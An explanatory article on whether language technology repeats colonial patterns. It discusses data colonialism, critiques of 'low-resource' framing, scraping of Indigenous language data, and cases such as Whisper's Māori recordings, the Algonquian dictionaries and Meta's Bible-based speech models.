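# Colonialism and language technology: is the extraction of language data a safety concern?

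## What does it mean to call language technology colonial?

Language technology is software that handles human speech and writing. It includes chatbots, machine translation, speech recognition, search and spelling correction. The research field behind it is called natural language processing (NLP). Since about 2020, some critics, including people who work in the field, have argued that NLP repeats patterns from the colonial era. They say companies and universities take text, recordings and labour from communities with little power, build products far away, and keep the control and the profit.

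The argument concerns most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, because only a small minority have much digital text. Researchers call the others "low-resource" languages, though critics dispute what the label implies. A marginalised language community here means a group of speakers whose language has little institutional support. It may number a few hundred people or, as with Yoruba in Nigeria, tens of millions.

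### How language systems are made

Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, are trained on text. Most of it comes from crawlers, which are programs that download web pages by the billion. Developers add books, computer code, transcripts and archives that they have licensed or simply found. They then use software to guess the language of each page and remove pages that look like junk. This software makes more mistakes in languages for which its makers had few examples.

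Training turns the text into a model. Software cuts the text into short pieces, or tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before it. If the model gave the true next token probability p, the penalty is −log p, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1 and about 6.9 for a probability of 1 in 1,000. Nobody needs to label the text at this stage, because the people who wrote it have already supplied the answers. Because the total is a sum over all the text, a language that makes up a ten-thousandth of the tokens affects the result only slightly.

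Paid workers then write sample answers, choose the better of two outputs, and flag violent or sexual material so that developers can steer the system away from it. Developers now use other models for some, but not all, of this work. After release, they can also draw on users' conversations to build the next version, unless a law, a contract or a privacy setting prevents it.

The older way to build a speech recogniser is to train a model on recordings paired with transcripts. In a newer method, the model first learns to fill in hidden stretches of untranscribed audio, then trains on a smaller transcribed set. This greatly reduces the amount of transcription needed, but it makes large collections of untranscribed recordings more valuable. For a language with a few thousand speakers, those recordings may be of elders who spoke to a linguist or a radio station decades ago and have since died.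 They may have agreed to a quite different use of the recordings, or never have been asked.

People therefore contribute to language technology when they write or speak, when they transcribe and label data, and when they use the finished product. They are usually paid only for transcribing and labelling.

### Colonialism and coloniality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* uses the term to describe European settlement, violent dispossession and political domination over the rest of the world from the sixteenth century onwards. Formal colonial rule ended in much of the world after 1945, but Indigenous peoples in countries such as Canada, Australia and New Zealand still live in states that settlers founded, and still contest the loss of their land.

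Colonial governments had policies on language as well as on land. The novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o went to school in Kenya under British rule. In *Decolonising the Mind* (1986), he recalls that teachers caned pupils caught speaking Gikuyu, their mother tongue, or made them wear a metal plate with words such as "I am stupid". To find the culprits, a teacher gave one child a button to pass on to the next child who spoke Gikuyu. Whoever held it at the end of the day had to say who had passed it to them, and that child had to do the same, back to the first. English was the way to a secondary school and a career. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) explains that for Ngũgĩ, decolonisation meant using education to put colonised people's own culture, language and self-worth back at the centre of their thinking.

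Linguists also worked under colonial rule, often for colonial governments. George Grierson, an official of the Indian Civil Service, directed the Linguistic Survey of India from the 1890s to 1928. He had local officials send him specimens of each form of speech in their districts, including a translation of the parable of the Prodigal Son and a standard list of words. Grierson and his assistants, rather than the Indian speakers who supplied the samples, decided where one language stopped and the next began. In Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the government brought in the linguist Clement Doke, who in 1931 recommended a single written standard for the several dialects of Shona. Scholars and speakers still use both men's work, which is partly why the history is awkward to judge.

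Kenya became independent in 1963, and English remained the language of its universities and higher courts. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano introduced the term "coloniality" around 1990 for patterns of power like this, which began under colonial rule and outlasted it. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) summarises his account of coloniality as control over four areas of social life: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge and subjectivity (roughly, how people understand themselves). The paper also takes a closely related definition from the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres: coloniality is the reproduction of hierarchies of race, gender and geopolitics that colonisers invented or used as tools of control. Under either definition, a practice can be colonial without a colony or any colonial intention, so the term applies widely and is easy to overuse.

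### How the idea reached AI

*Data colonialism* (Couldry and Mejias, 2018) makes the most ambitious version of the argument, claiming that companies are appropriating human life itself by converting it into data they can profit from. Nick Couldry is a sociologist of media at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, who is originally from Mexico, teaches communication studies at SUNY Oswego.

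Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, group a very wide range of companies into what they call the social quantification sector. It covers makers of phones and digital assistants, platforms such as Facebook and Baidu, data brokers, and firms such as Uber whose services depend on data from daily life. They reject the slogan that data is the new oil, because oil is in the ground before anybody drills for it, whereas a conversation yields no data until somebody builds a service that records it.

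In Prithwi's *Q&A with Ulises A. Mejias, co-author of Data Grab* (2025), Mejias traces the idea to reading the Requerimiento, a legal declaration. Before Spanish conquerors seized a town, they read it aloud in Spanish to people who did not speak the language. It reminded him of the terms of service that users accept without being able to understand them.

A resemblance of this kind would support a metaphor, which is what Jim Thatcher and colleagues offered when they proposed the phrase "data colonialism" in 2016. Couldry and Mejias go further in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, arguing that data extraction is a new stage of colonialism, one that may prepare a new stage of capitalism as the first landgrab did. Their argument is partly historical. Industrial capitalism grew out of colonial seizure, with slave plantations supplying cotton, wealth and methods of managing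 labour, so capitalism did not simply leave colonialism behind. They also argue that colonial methods varied from place to place but always served to extract and dispossess, as data extraction now does on a vast scale. It also has the same kind of justification, in which a few parties treat their own view of the world as universal reason and the resource as free for the taking. Couldry and Mejias grant that physical violence plays a smaller part this time, that power has two centres, China and the West, and that the disruption to ways of life may be less visible.

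The thesis depends almost entirely on defining colonialism by its function. Readers who accept that definition will find the continuity hard to deny, but those who define colonialism by settlement, violent dispossession and political rule will see little more than a likeness, as critics of the term have argued. The thesis also cannot settle particular cases. Mejias told Prithwi that he and Couldry were attempting a "meta-theory", and that they left detailed case studies to researchers who know the places concerned.

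If data colonialism can happen wherever there are people, then an English speaker posting on Reddit from Ohio is also among the colonised, which fits poorly with the debate about language. Couldry and Mejias accept this, and add that the harm is worst where it comes on top of the older colonialism. In their 2024 Truthout essay, *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data. Here's How We Stop Them*, they apply the thesis to generative AI and compare the use of people's emails, photos and videos as training material with the British claim that Australia was *terra nullius*, no one's land. They argue that copyright lawsuits by novelists and newspapers do not address most of this appropriation.

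Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind, moved the focus from data to algorithms. They use "algorithmic coloniality" to mean the way algorithms used across unequal societies affect who gets resources, how people behave and whom existing systems discriminate against. They describe five "sites" of coloniality, which are cases of structural inequality that can be identified historically as continuations of colonial arrangements.

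| Form of coloniality | Site | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Oppression | Algorithmic decision systems | Hate-speech detectors that mark Black and queer vernacular as toxic |
| Exploitation | Ghost work | Labelling of training data at very low pay, in extreme cases by prisoners |
| Exploitation | Beta-testing | Cambridge Analytica's trials of election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, where data protection was weaker than in Britain |
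| Dispossession | National policy and AI governance | The refusal of India, Indonesia and South Africa to sign a 2019 declaration on data flows that did not reflect their priorities |
| Dispossession | International development | Aid projects that bring paternalism and surveillance with them |

A sceptic could explain several of these examples by poverty and weak regulation, without mentioning empire. Ghost work, the labelling that people do out of sight of a system's users, is a stronger example. Couldry and Mejias described a similar case to D'Alton, of the LSE Review of Books, in which people in the Philippines watch violent videos for very low wages so that YouTube's users don't have to see them. Mohamed and colleagues point out that many ghost workers live in former colonies, though they also acknowledge that the work brings economic development and flexible hours. Low wages might have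 drawn the work there anyway, but labelling text for an English-language chatbot takes good English, which is widespread in Kenya, India and the Philippines largely because British and American administrations put it into the schools. Colonial history therefore helps explain where this work is done, whether or not one calls the work colonial.

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), Abeba Birhane is at least as concerned with imported technology products as with the extraction of data, which is Couldry and Mejias's main subject. One of her examples is Facebook's announcement in 2016 that it would map the population density of most of Africa from satellite images and population data. She argues that the company thus gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about the continent's people. She also objects to talk of "mining" a "data rich continent", which treats people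 as raw material.

She also complains that imported tools often fit badly and crowd out local ones. Her example of poor fit comes from medicine. Mammography, a success in rich countries, does little to reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, reach a doctor at a later stage and have fewer treatments available. As evidence of crowding out, she reports that Nigeria imports 90% of its software, though this figure comes from a campaigning website and is best taken as a rough indication. She objects to a business model and says explicitly that she does not reject AI, or even AI from the West. She praises a Kenyan team's model for spotting disease in cassava plants.

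Birhane contrasts an older colonialism led by governments with an algorithmic one led by corporations, though she calls the line between them fuzzy. Mejias would draw little distinction. He told Prithwi that colonial enterprise was a partnership of firms and states from the start, and gave the East India Company as an example. The history of speech data gives his view some support. In the 2010s the Babel programme of IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, paid for telephone recordings in languages such as Pashto, Zulu and Lao.

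### Taking, imposing and excluding

None of these three works is mainly about language technology. Birhane's cases come from lending apps, identity schemes and surveillance cameras, and Couldry and Mejias write chiefly about platforms. Researchers in and around NLP, including Steven Bird and Lane Schwartz, applied the argument to NLP. In the process, several accusations have tended to merge into one. Mollema, following the political theorist Daniel Butt, defines colonialism as a combination of domination, cultural imposition and exploitation. A similar division helps to separate the accusations.

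Taking concerns the texts, recordings and labour that leave a community. "Extraction" refers to the objectionable cases, in which the community has little say in the use and little share in the benefit. A recording project is not extraction if the speakers agreed to it, were paid and received something they wanted. Scraping a large American newspaper is not extraction either, although the newspaper may have a strong copyright claim. The evidence for or against a charge of taking is found in consent forms, contracts, pay and licences.

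Imposing means bringing something into a language community from outside, such as a spelling standard, a category that merges two languages into one, or a public service that works only in English. Doke's Shona report is an early parallel to the decisions engineers now make about which written form of a language a system will accept. To assess imposition, one would look at how well the product works for its users and whether people give up their own language to use it.

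Excluding a community means leaving it out of decisions about what to collect, which variety of its language to treat as standard, and who may use the result and for what. This differs from a language's absence from products, since a community may prefer to stay out of a translation service, and a service may include a language without its community's agreement.

A company can commit one of these wrongs without committing another. It could pay every speaker well for recordings and still decide how the language is spelled without consulting any of them. A Spanish-only telephone helpline in the Andes imposes Spanish on Quechua speakers even if no Quechua data was taken from them. The remedies can also conflict. Freeing people from English-only tools requires building a speech recogniser for their own language, which requires the same kind of recordings whose collection is in dispute. A community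 with the power to decide can settle that trade-off either way, which is a reason to regard excluding communities from decisions as the most basic of these wrongs.

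## How does the argument against language research run?

The NLP researchers who took up the colonial critique argue in different ways, and none of them sets the argument out step by step. Put in order, the steps they share are roughly these:

1. To build language technology, researchers and companies treat a language as data, meaning text and recordings that they can copy and use without the people who produced them.
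2. In marginalised communities, they usually give speakers little say over this, and speakers get little out of it.
3. This arrangement continues relations that colonial rule set up.
4. Treating languages this way pushes aside the people who know them, and can add to the pressures that make communities stop speaking them.
5. A community has the right to decide what outsiders do with its language.
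6. People who violate that right, or add to the damage, do wrong even if they mean well.

The conclusion is that researchers and companies should not collect or use a community's language data unless the community wants the work and has real control over it.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical, though step 3 also depends on what one counts as colonial. Steps 5 and 6 are moral. The conclusion needs only steps 1, 2, 5 and 6, because it is already wrong to deny speakers a decision they have a right to make. The history in step 3 explains how speakers came to have so little power, and arguably adds a debt. The language loss in step 4 adds a further harm. Steps 3 and 4 are the hardest to prove, but a reader who doubts both can still accept the conclusion.

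### Zero resources, gold data and unwritten languages

Bird (2020) makes the case in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*. He was a computational linguist at Charles Darwin University in northern Australia and had spent much of his career building tools to record endangered languages. He starts from a 2019 conference at UNESCO in Paris, whose organisers had warned that languages without language technology would be "less and less used". Lorna Williams, of the Lil'wat First Nation in Canada, told the audience that the task was to maintain Indigenous languages in Indigenous people's own ways. Bird agrees with her and criticises three phrases that his colleagues use without much thought.

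The "zero resource scenario" is the research problem of working out the sounds and words of a language from recordings alone. *Exploiting Cross-Lingual Knowledge in Unsupervised Acoustic Modeling for Low-Resource Languages* (2020), a thesis, defines it as having untranscribed speech and no linguistic knowledge of the language. *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2020* (2020) describes a competition in which entrants had to find sound-like and word-like units in raw audio. Its organisers gave two reasons for it. Children learn to speak long before they can read, so it should be possible to learn a language without text, and thousands of languages lack the text or expertise that ordinary speech systems require.

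Bird doubts that anybody is in this position. After centuries of colonial rule, missions and linguistic fieldwork, he says, there is always a word list, linguists know which family the language belongs to, and there may well be texts, translations and people to ask. He retells a linguist's story about a speech scientist who wanted his recordings and their translations, but not his transcriptions, dictionary or list of sounds, and who saw no need to talk to a speaker. *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022) quotes the linguist's account at greater length, including the remark that computer scientists found the goal of working from recordings and translations alone much more interesting than a good speech recogniser. Bird says the scenario disenfranchises local authorities, meaning that it is designed to make the people who know the language unnecessary.

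Bird overstates the point slightly, because in 2018 linguists at Lund University announced that they had come across Jedek, a previously unrecorded language with about 280 speakers in Malaysia. But the linguists could ask Jedek's speakers about it, and that is the part of Bird's point that matters. The rules of the competition also support his case. The organisers judged entries against "gold" transcriptions, so someone who knew the language had already transcribed the speech, and the organisers simulated ignorance by withholding the transcriptions from the entrants. This is reasonable in a study of how infants learn, and in 2022 Bird exempted child language acquisition from his objection, but it is harder to defend as a description of what an endangered language community needs.

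"Gold data" is the set of human answers that researchers score a system against. For speech, the ideal is a clean recording of one person talking, with a faithful transcript. Bird complains that researchers treat the transcript as a neutral fact. Suppose an elder telling a story starts a sentence twice and then uses an English word. The transcriber must decide whether to write down the false start, whose spelling to follow, and whether the English word now belongs to the language. Those decisions are no longer visible when the file reaches an engineer, who sees only an amount of data and an error rate. The demand for exhaustive transcripts also creates a lot of dull work for speakers and linguists. It can embarrass speakers too, many of whom would rather leave a polished version than a permanent record of their slips.

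Nobody can improve a system without some way of scoring it, as an engineer could point out, but this doesn't settle who should decide which answers are right. Speakers of the language could decide, but in the arrangement Bird describes, they supply the data and somebody else sets the standard.

The third phrase, "unwritten language", sounds like plain description. According to *Speech-to-Speech Translation For A Real-world Unwritten Language* (2022), more than 40% of the world's languages have no written form. Bird worries that people who use the phrase have usually already decided that the language needs a spelling system, then texts, then the standard set of tools. They then count the language as deficient for lacking something its speakers may never have missed. He quotes an Aboriginal language centre in the Kimberley, in Western Australia, where people talk of reviving languages the way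 the old people passed them on, out on their land and by word of mouth.

This objection has less force against the speech translation project, which tried to translate speech directly into speech so that the language would not need a standard spelling. But the choice of Taiwanese Hokkien as its test language shows how loosely engineers use the word "unwritten", since a church newspaper in Taiwan was already printing in romanised Hokkien in 1885.

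### From data collection to language loss

Bird's boldest claim is that a preoccupation with data might "reenact the causes of language endangerment". Languages rarely die because they lack a dictionary. In Australia, governments denigrated Aboriginal languages and punished children for speaking them, and parents stopped passing them on. Bird thinks data collection can do something similar on a small scale. Outsiders decide what the problem is, record the language, and take the recordings to an archive run by outsiders. Speakers who see their language treated as a commodity lose interest in the project or come to resent it. Meanwhile, the injustices that made people give up the language remain, because software doesn't address them.

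His evidence is what he saw while living and working in an Aboriginal community, not measurements, and he hedges his claims with "might". He points out that the optimists have no measurements either. He finds "scant evidence" that 25 years of projects to document endangered languages have done much to save them, and he notes that language technologists do not systematically test their claim to be helping.

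Some cases suggest that documents matter more than Bird allows. The Wampanoag of Massachusetts had lost their last fluent speakers by the late nineteenth century. From 1993, the Mashpee Wampanoag linguist Jessie Little Doe Baird led a revival that drew on old deeds, letters and a Bible that an English missionary had printed in 1663. These colonial records became very useful once Wampanoag people were in charge of them, which suggests that recording a language is not harmful in itself and that much depends on who runs the work afterwards. Bird would probably agree, since he recommends using existing archives before collecting anything new.

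He includes his own work in the criticism, saying that his papers from 2003 to 2014 on digital preservation, training and recording apps put capturing data ahead of local self-determination. About five years before the 2020 paper, he went to Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, hoping to capture language on an even larger scale. In a 2022 talk, *Multiword Expressions and the Low-Resource Scenario*, he recalled that his early attempts to collect data in an Aboriginal community "were thwarted". He could see no obvious role there for speech recognition, parsing or translation, and turned to tasks that suited local interests, under the authority of the elders.

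Bird's admission is more credible than an accusation because he had little to gain from it, but it is still one researcher's experience in one part of Australia. *How can NLP Help Revitalize Endangered Languages?* (2022), a study of Cherokee, cites Bird and agrees that Indigenous voices and needs belong at the centre of research, then describes how NLP could support people learning the language. Bird also writes that it would be counterproductive for his colleagues to drop their interest in Indigenous languages. He warns only that no community speaks with a single voice and that years of work may come to nothing.

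### Why "low-resource" may be the wrong label

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body in NLP, gave its 2022 conference the theme "from Low Resource to Endangered Languages". That wording places all languages on one scale, according to how much text they have. A language at the bottom, such as Yupik, which is spoken in Alaska and Siberia, then looks like English with much less text. The obvious remedy is to collect more text or invent methods that need less of it.

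Lane Schwartz, a computational linguist at the University of Alaska Fairbanks who has worked on Yupik, rejects the resource scale in *Primum Non Nocere* (2022). He writes that endangered Indigenous languages are "not merely very low resource languages". One of his reasons is political. He argues that Indigenous communities are sovereign, so their governing bodies have rightful authority over their languages and data, much as a national government has over its archives. He cites the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), whose Article 31 covers control of cultural heritage and of intellectual property in it. A researcher who thinks only about the shortage of text will not ask whose permission is needed. However, the Declaration is not a binding treaty, and Australian courts have declined to recognise Aboriginal sovereignty, so in some countries Schwartz is describing what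 the law ought to be rather than what it is.

Schwartz also describes why these languages have so few speakers and so little text. Colonial authorities took children from their communities, suppressed the languages and treated the people as objects of study. Researchers took part in this. Schwartz quotes the Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith, who wrote that research had told Indigenous people things they already knew and "made careers for people who already had jobs". On this view, Yupik is short of data because of this history, and a newcomer asking for recordings inherits the reputation of earlier visitors.

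His remaining reason is that, in his view, NLP researchers assume without saying so that science is value-neutral and that observation and logic give a complete account of reality. He wants them to recognise Indigenous philosophies of science, which put relationships at the centre, as equally valid. One small symptom, he says, is that papers often don't name the language they study when it is English.

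This is the least persuasive part of his case, and the one he needs least. Someone can believe that an error rate is an objective fact and still accept that a Yupik council should decide who records its elders. Philosophers have not settled whether two philosophies of science are equally valid, and an argument about permission should not depend on the answer.

From this Schwartz derives a set of ethical obligations, the strictest of which is to do no harm. He concludes that it is better not to engage than to engage and cause harm, a more cautious position than Bird's. *It's how you do things that matters* (Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, 2024) builds on both men's work but starts from the simpler premise that NLP for Indigenous languages should primarily serve Indigenous communities. That premise is easier to accept than Schwartz's philosophy and leads to much the same conclusion.

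### When nobody meets a speaker

Bird and Schwartz mostly had in mind a researcher who visits a community, or at least asks for its recordings. Developers of large language models don't have to do either. A crawler copies a Yoruba news site along with billions of other pages, and no one at the company may ever know. There is no consent form and no meeting where the site's writers could refuse, and they usually cannot find out afterwards whether their text was used. Bird's advice to build relationships slowly, over tea by a fire, is of little use here because no one from the company meets the community.

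Scraping also affects datasets that researchers share openly. African researchers built open datasets such as MasakhaNER 2.0, a collection of news text with the names of people and places marked, so that they and others could work on African languages. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) reports that such datasets have ended up in the training data of commercial models. The paper describes the exchange as asymmetric because language communities raise the commercial value of the models and get limited benefit in return. It proposes a kind of reverse extraction, in which researchers prompt the models for text in Hausa and Fongbe and use the output to build new resources. However, the models often slip into English when writing Hausa and into French when writing Fongbe.

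The newer version of the argument is about selling tools as well as taking data. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) describe institutions, mostly in the Global North, that take data from communities in the Global South, build models with it and sell the tools back to the same people. In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, Bird (2026) makes much the same argument about the commons in general, saying that companies turn public goods such as Wikipedia into private ones. He also calls the "data free-for-all" a violation of Indigenous sovereignty.

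"Sold back" can mislead, because many people use chatbots for free, and a student in Kano who gets help with her chemistry homework in Hausa receives a real benefit. The accusation is more plausible as a complaint about how the benefits are shared and who controls the service. The company sets the price, can withdraw the service, and decides how good its Hausa needs to be.

Khanna and Li share Schwartz's dislike of the term "low-resource" but apply the complaint far more widely. Their main example is Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence in the sources developers use for training. Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence, so a lack of speakers cannot explain the shortage of Javanese data. They argue that "low-resource" makes the shortage sound like a property of Javanese, when institutions chose to invest in some languages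 and neglected others. They prefer "systematically under-resourced". *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) makes a related complaint by comparing the situation to the story of Achilles and the tortoise, since the well-studied languages have a head start and the rest can never catch up.

They also trace a line from missionary linguistics to NLP. Missionaries described languages as separate objects with clear boundaries, international standards bodies later gave each one a code, and engineers now collect a dataset for each code. Schneider and Migge draw similar parallels in *The colonial roots and continuities of AI language culture*. The link is partly material, because some commercial systems still depend on translations and grammars that missionaries wrote.

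Khanna and Li complain both that languages are invisible to the models and that developers have taken a great deal from them. These complaints are in tension, because developers have taken very little from a language that is invisible to their models. Both can be fair when they concern different languages or different wrongs. A company may have used every Hausa page it could find, while speakers of a smaller Nigerian language have lost no text but have no service. The Hausa speakers might want payment or a veto, and speakers of the smaller language might want investment or might want the company to stay away.

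### Intent, history and size

None of these writers thinks the wrong depends on bad intentions. Schwartz says that work by well-meaning outsiders often strikes Indigenous communities as irrelevant at best and exploitative at worst. In *Mind the data gap(s)*, Markl (2022) examines speech datasets and writes that good intentions are "not an excuse" for gaps that cause harm. She adds that filling the gaps can also do harm. Prisons in the United States use speech recognition to monitor inmates' calls, so a system that recognized more accents would make the monitoring more effective. Bird (2026) credits language engineers with good motives and says he does not blame individuals.

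People judge many other wrongs this way. A museum that bought a stolen carving in good faith still has someone else's carving. Intent does affect blame, so an engineer who never learned where a dataset came from deserves less of it than a manager who was told and went ahead. But ignorance has been a weaker excuse since 2022, when the ACL published Bird's and Schwartz's warnings at its own conferences.

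The historical claim (step 3) has weaker support. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, tried to test it with writing systems. Models break some scripts into many more tokens than others, and companies often charge by the token, so users of those scripts can pay more. Fukui tested 45 scripts for a causal chain in which imperial conquest reduces the number of speakers, fewer speakers produce less web text, and less web text leads to inefficient tokenisation. After accounting for speakers and web text, Fukui found no detectable direct effect of empire (p = 0.39). That fits the theory, in which conquest affects tokenisation only through speakers and web text. But the confidence interval for the whole chain had one end very close to zero, and Fukui calls the evidence suggestive rather than confirmatory.

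Fukui opens with Adlam, a script for the Fulani language. Models handle it very badly, and someone using it pays roughly twenty times what an English user pays for the same content. The example is awkward because two teenagers in Guinea invented Adlam in the 1980s, a generation after French rule ended, so no colonial power suppressed it.

Colonial history also doesn't fully explain the contrast between Javanese and Icelandic. Denmark ruled Iceland for centuries, and Iceland became a republic only in 1944, but it is now a wealthy state that does its business in Icelandic. Indonesian nationalists chose a form of Malay as their national language instead of Javanese, partly to avoid favouring the largest ethnic group. Dutch rule shaped the situation in which they chose, but the choice was theirs. Colonial history is part of the explanation for Javanese, but money and later language policy are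 probably at least as large a part.

Language loss (step 4) has the weakest evidence. Bird's version rests on fieldwork. Khanna and Li propose a version for chatbots, in which models work badly in a language, so its speakers write online in another one, which leaves less text for training and makes the next models worse. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they acknowledge that their data come from a single point in time and cannot show whether the gaps are widening. In 2026 Bird suggested a different route, in which large amounts of machine-written content in dominant languages crowd out local ones. Better models for small languages would help if Khanna and Li are right, but might make little difference if Bird is. Nobody has followed similar communities with and without the technology for long enough to tell.

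Of the steps the conclusion needs, the community's right to decide (step 5) is the most open to challenge, at least for large languages. A Yupik village has a council that can say yes or no, but nobody can sign an agreement for 69 million Javanese speakers. The Indonesian government could claim to, but it has its own reasons for promoting Indonesian. For Javanese, the argument has to rely instead on individual consent, fair pay, copyright and ordinary democratic politics. These are weaker grounds for a veto, though they may be good grounds for a share of the proceeds.

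Bird drew a similar distinction in 2022, quoting the researcher Roland Kuhn, who called it ridiculous to apply one term both to Tamil, with 75 million speakers and a written tradition thousands of years old, and to Cree, with 75,000 speakers and few written texts. Bird would use "low-resource" only for languages that could realistically become standardised. Khanna and Li want spell-checkers, keyboards and, where necessary, standard spellings for the large neglected languages, together with community control of the data. That list is sensible for Javanese, but in Arnhem Land it could easily become another case of outsiders deciding what a language lacks.

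## What happened when language data were taken without permission?

A community's agreement is easiest to check when the community has organisations that can say yes or no. The Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project in Canada works with several such organisations. The Algonquian languages, which include Cree, Innu and Atikamekw, are spoken from the Atlantic to the Rocky Mountains. For more than twenty years, the project has hosted dictionaries, verb guides and lessons that linguists and Indigenous editors built together. It also runs a linguistic atlas with 25,108 sound files from 68 speakers. Anyone can use the dictionaries for free, and people look up more than a million words in them each year.

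In 2024 Marie-Odile Junker, a linguist at Carleton University who works on the project, described three events from the previous year. She withheld the names of the people and languages involved to protect her Indigenous partners, so outsiders cannot check the details or hear the other side.

### The Algonquian dictionaries

In July 2023, linguists at a European university who were using AI to study how word forms change wrote to the project. They had worked mostly on Indo-European languages and wanted Algonquian verb guides and a dictionary of the family's reconstructed ancestor to make their sample less biased. They asked to be sent the files or allowed to copy them from the website, and whether they could later archive the data openly. After a video meeting and further exchanges, the two sides drafted a restrictive agreement that respected OCAP, the data principles of First Nations in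 Canada. The Indigenous group concerned still declined, and the linguists accepted this and left Algonquian languages out of their study.

The group declined because of what another team had done. A computer science professor had tried to recruit Indigenous organisations and scholars to a machine translation project for one of the languages, and they had said they were not interested at the moment. In March 2023 the professor's students asked the dictionary project for its databases anyway. They learned that they needed the language group's permission, but the team copied all the dictionary's trilingual example sentences without it. The public could not access these sentences as a collection. In October the team presented its experiments at a conference as a collaboration with the Indigenous group. One of the dictionary's Indigenous editors was at the conference and noticed.

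The Indigenous organisations and the dictionary's four editors signed a letter asking the team to delete the data from every repository, corpus and backup, and to stop calling the work a collaboration. Junker does not say whether the team complied. The editors would have had trouble checking, since they could not inspect the team's backups.

In the remaining case, which did not depend on AI, a web design company had permission on paper. It offered to improve the look of an Indigenous institution's database of oral stories, and the person who signed the contract did not know how the database worked. The company scraped the audio, video and text from the public pages, rebuilt the database with many mistakes, and put it on a commercial server whose terms nobody at the institution knew. The institution paid a large sum for this, and Junker thinks a tenth of it would probably have covered a proper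 update.

The project then became less open. It halted some of its work on better search, open-source code, open access and APIs, which let other software use the data. It also posted a notice on its dictionaries and verb apps prohibiting data mining and scraping. The first draft prohibited them only "without permission", but the team removed that exception because it did not have enough staff to handle requests and consult everyone with a stake in each dictionary. Even researchers as careful as the European linguists would now find a flat refusal on the website. Those who took data without asking have therefore made things worse for people who ask first, and for the learners and teachers who might have had better tools.

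### Whisper and the Māori recordings

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, about 0.2% of the total.

The strongest response came from Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand that has archived its broadcasts since 1990 and built its own Māori speech recogniser. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) complained that commentators were focused on image generators and artists' copyright and had hardly noticed Whisper. Their main questions, quoted by Willison (2023), were where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build something from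 the data and openly release the result.

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how their data could be used and retraining Whisper without the Māori recordings. Another user replied that only OpenAI had the training data, so only OpenAI could retrain the model. As a workaround, they suggested that developers set the probability of Māori to zero when Whisper selects a language, which it does before it starts transcribing. But every developer who uses Whisper would have to do this, and the model would keep whatever it had learned from the recordings. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku then wrote in the thread that the station did not want access to the data. It wanted to know what the recordings were and how OpenAI had obtained them, which Whisper's users could not answer.

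The figure of 1,381 hours may be too high. OpenAI used software to identify the language of each recording, and its researchers reported that most of the audio labelled as Welsh in their translation data was English. The Māori audio could have the same problem, and nobody outside the company can check. OpenAI did not respond to Chandran's request for comment.

Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Chandran that generative AI could "absolutely" help to revive Indigenous languages, but that Māori should decide whether Apple's Siri speaks Māori. The station had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station uses the control it has kept. One update to its speech recogniser lowered the overall error rate but garbled words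 in which northern speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", turning *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless *haka mua*. The station's language specialists would not approve the update until engineers had fixed the problem, partly by adding about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variety.

A company that relied on standard tests could easily miss a fault like this. OpenAI evaluated Whisper on FLEURS, a collection of recordings of people reading translated Wikipedia sentences. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024) reviewed the Māori part as if marking a student's work. They found that it had only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation, and that a translator had described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. As Te Hiku's recogniser got better at transcribing elders born before 1930, it got worse on FLEURS. The station keeps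 its test recordings private to protect the community's control over them, so outsiders cannot fully check its comparisons.

Māori critics disagree about who is to blame. Speaking to Chandran, the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru compared data to land and warned that people without sovereignty over their data would be colonised again. On his blog, however, Taiuru calls Māori "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising the language. One of his examples is an online Māori dictionary that charges its users. He complains that nobody speaks out until a Māori-owned business is threatened.

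Te Hiku still has its archive and a speech recogniser that it prefers to OpenAI's Whisper. Māori lost a say in whether and how OpenAI used recordings of their language. That is a real loss if communities have a right to decide, but someone who rejects that right would find little other damage here.

### Meta's Bible recordings

Meta was more open about its sources. In 2023 it released speech models for more than 1,100 languages. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main source of data was recordings of people reading the New Testament, which Meta obtained with the matching text from the Christian organisation Faith Comes By Hearing and two Bible websites. These provided 44,700 hours of paired speech and text in 1,107 languages. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024), which examines the use of religious texts in NLP, notes that Meta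 also used untranscribed Bible stories, songs and sermons from Global Recordings Network, a missionary organisation. Meta said in *Preserving the World's Language Diversity Through AI* (2023) that it had turned to religious texts because the largest existing speech datasets covered at most 100 languages, and that it hoped the models would help preserve the world's languages.

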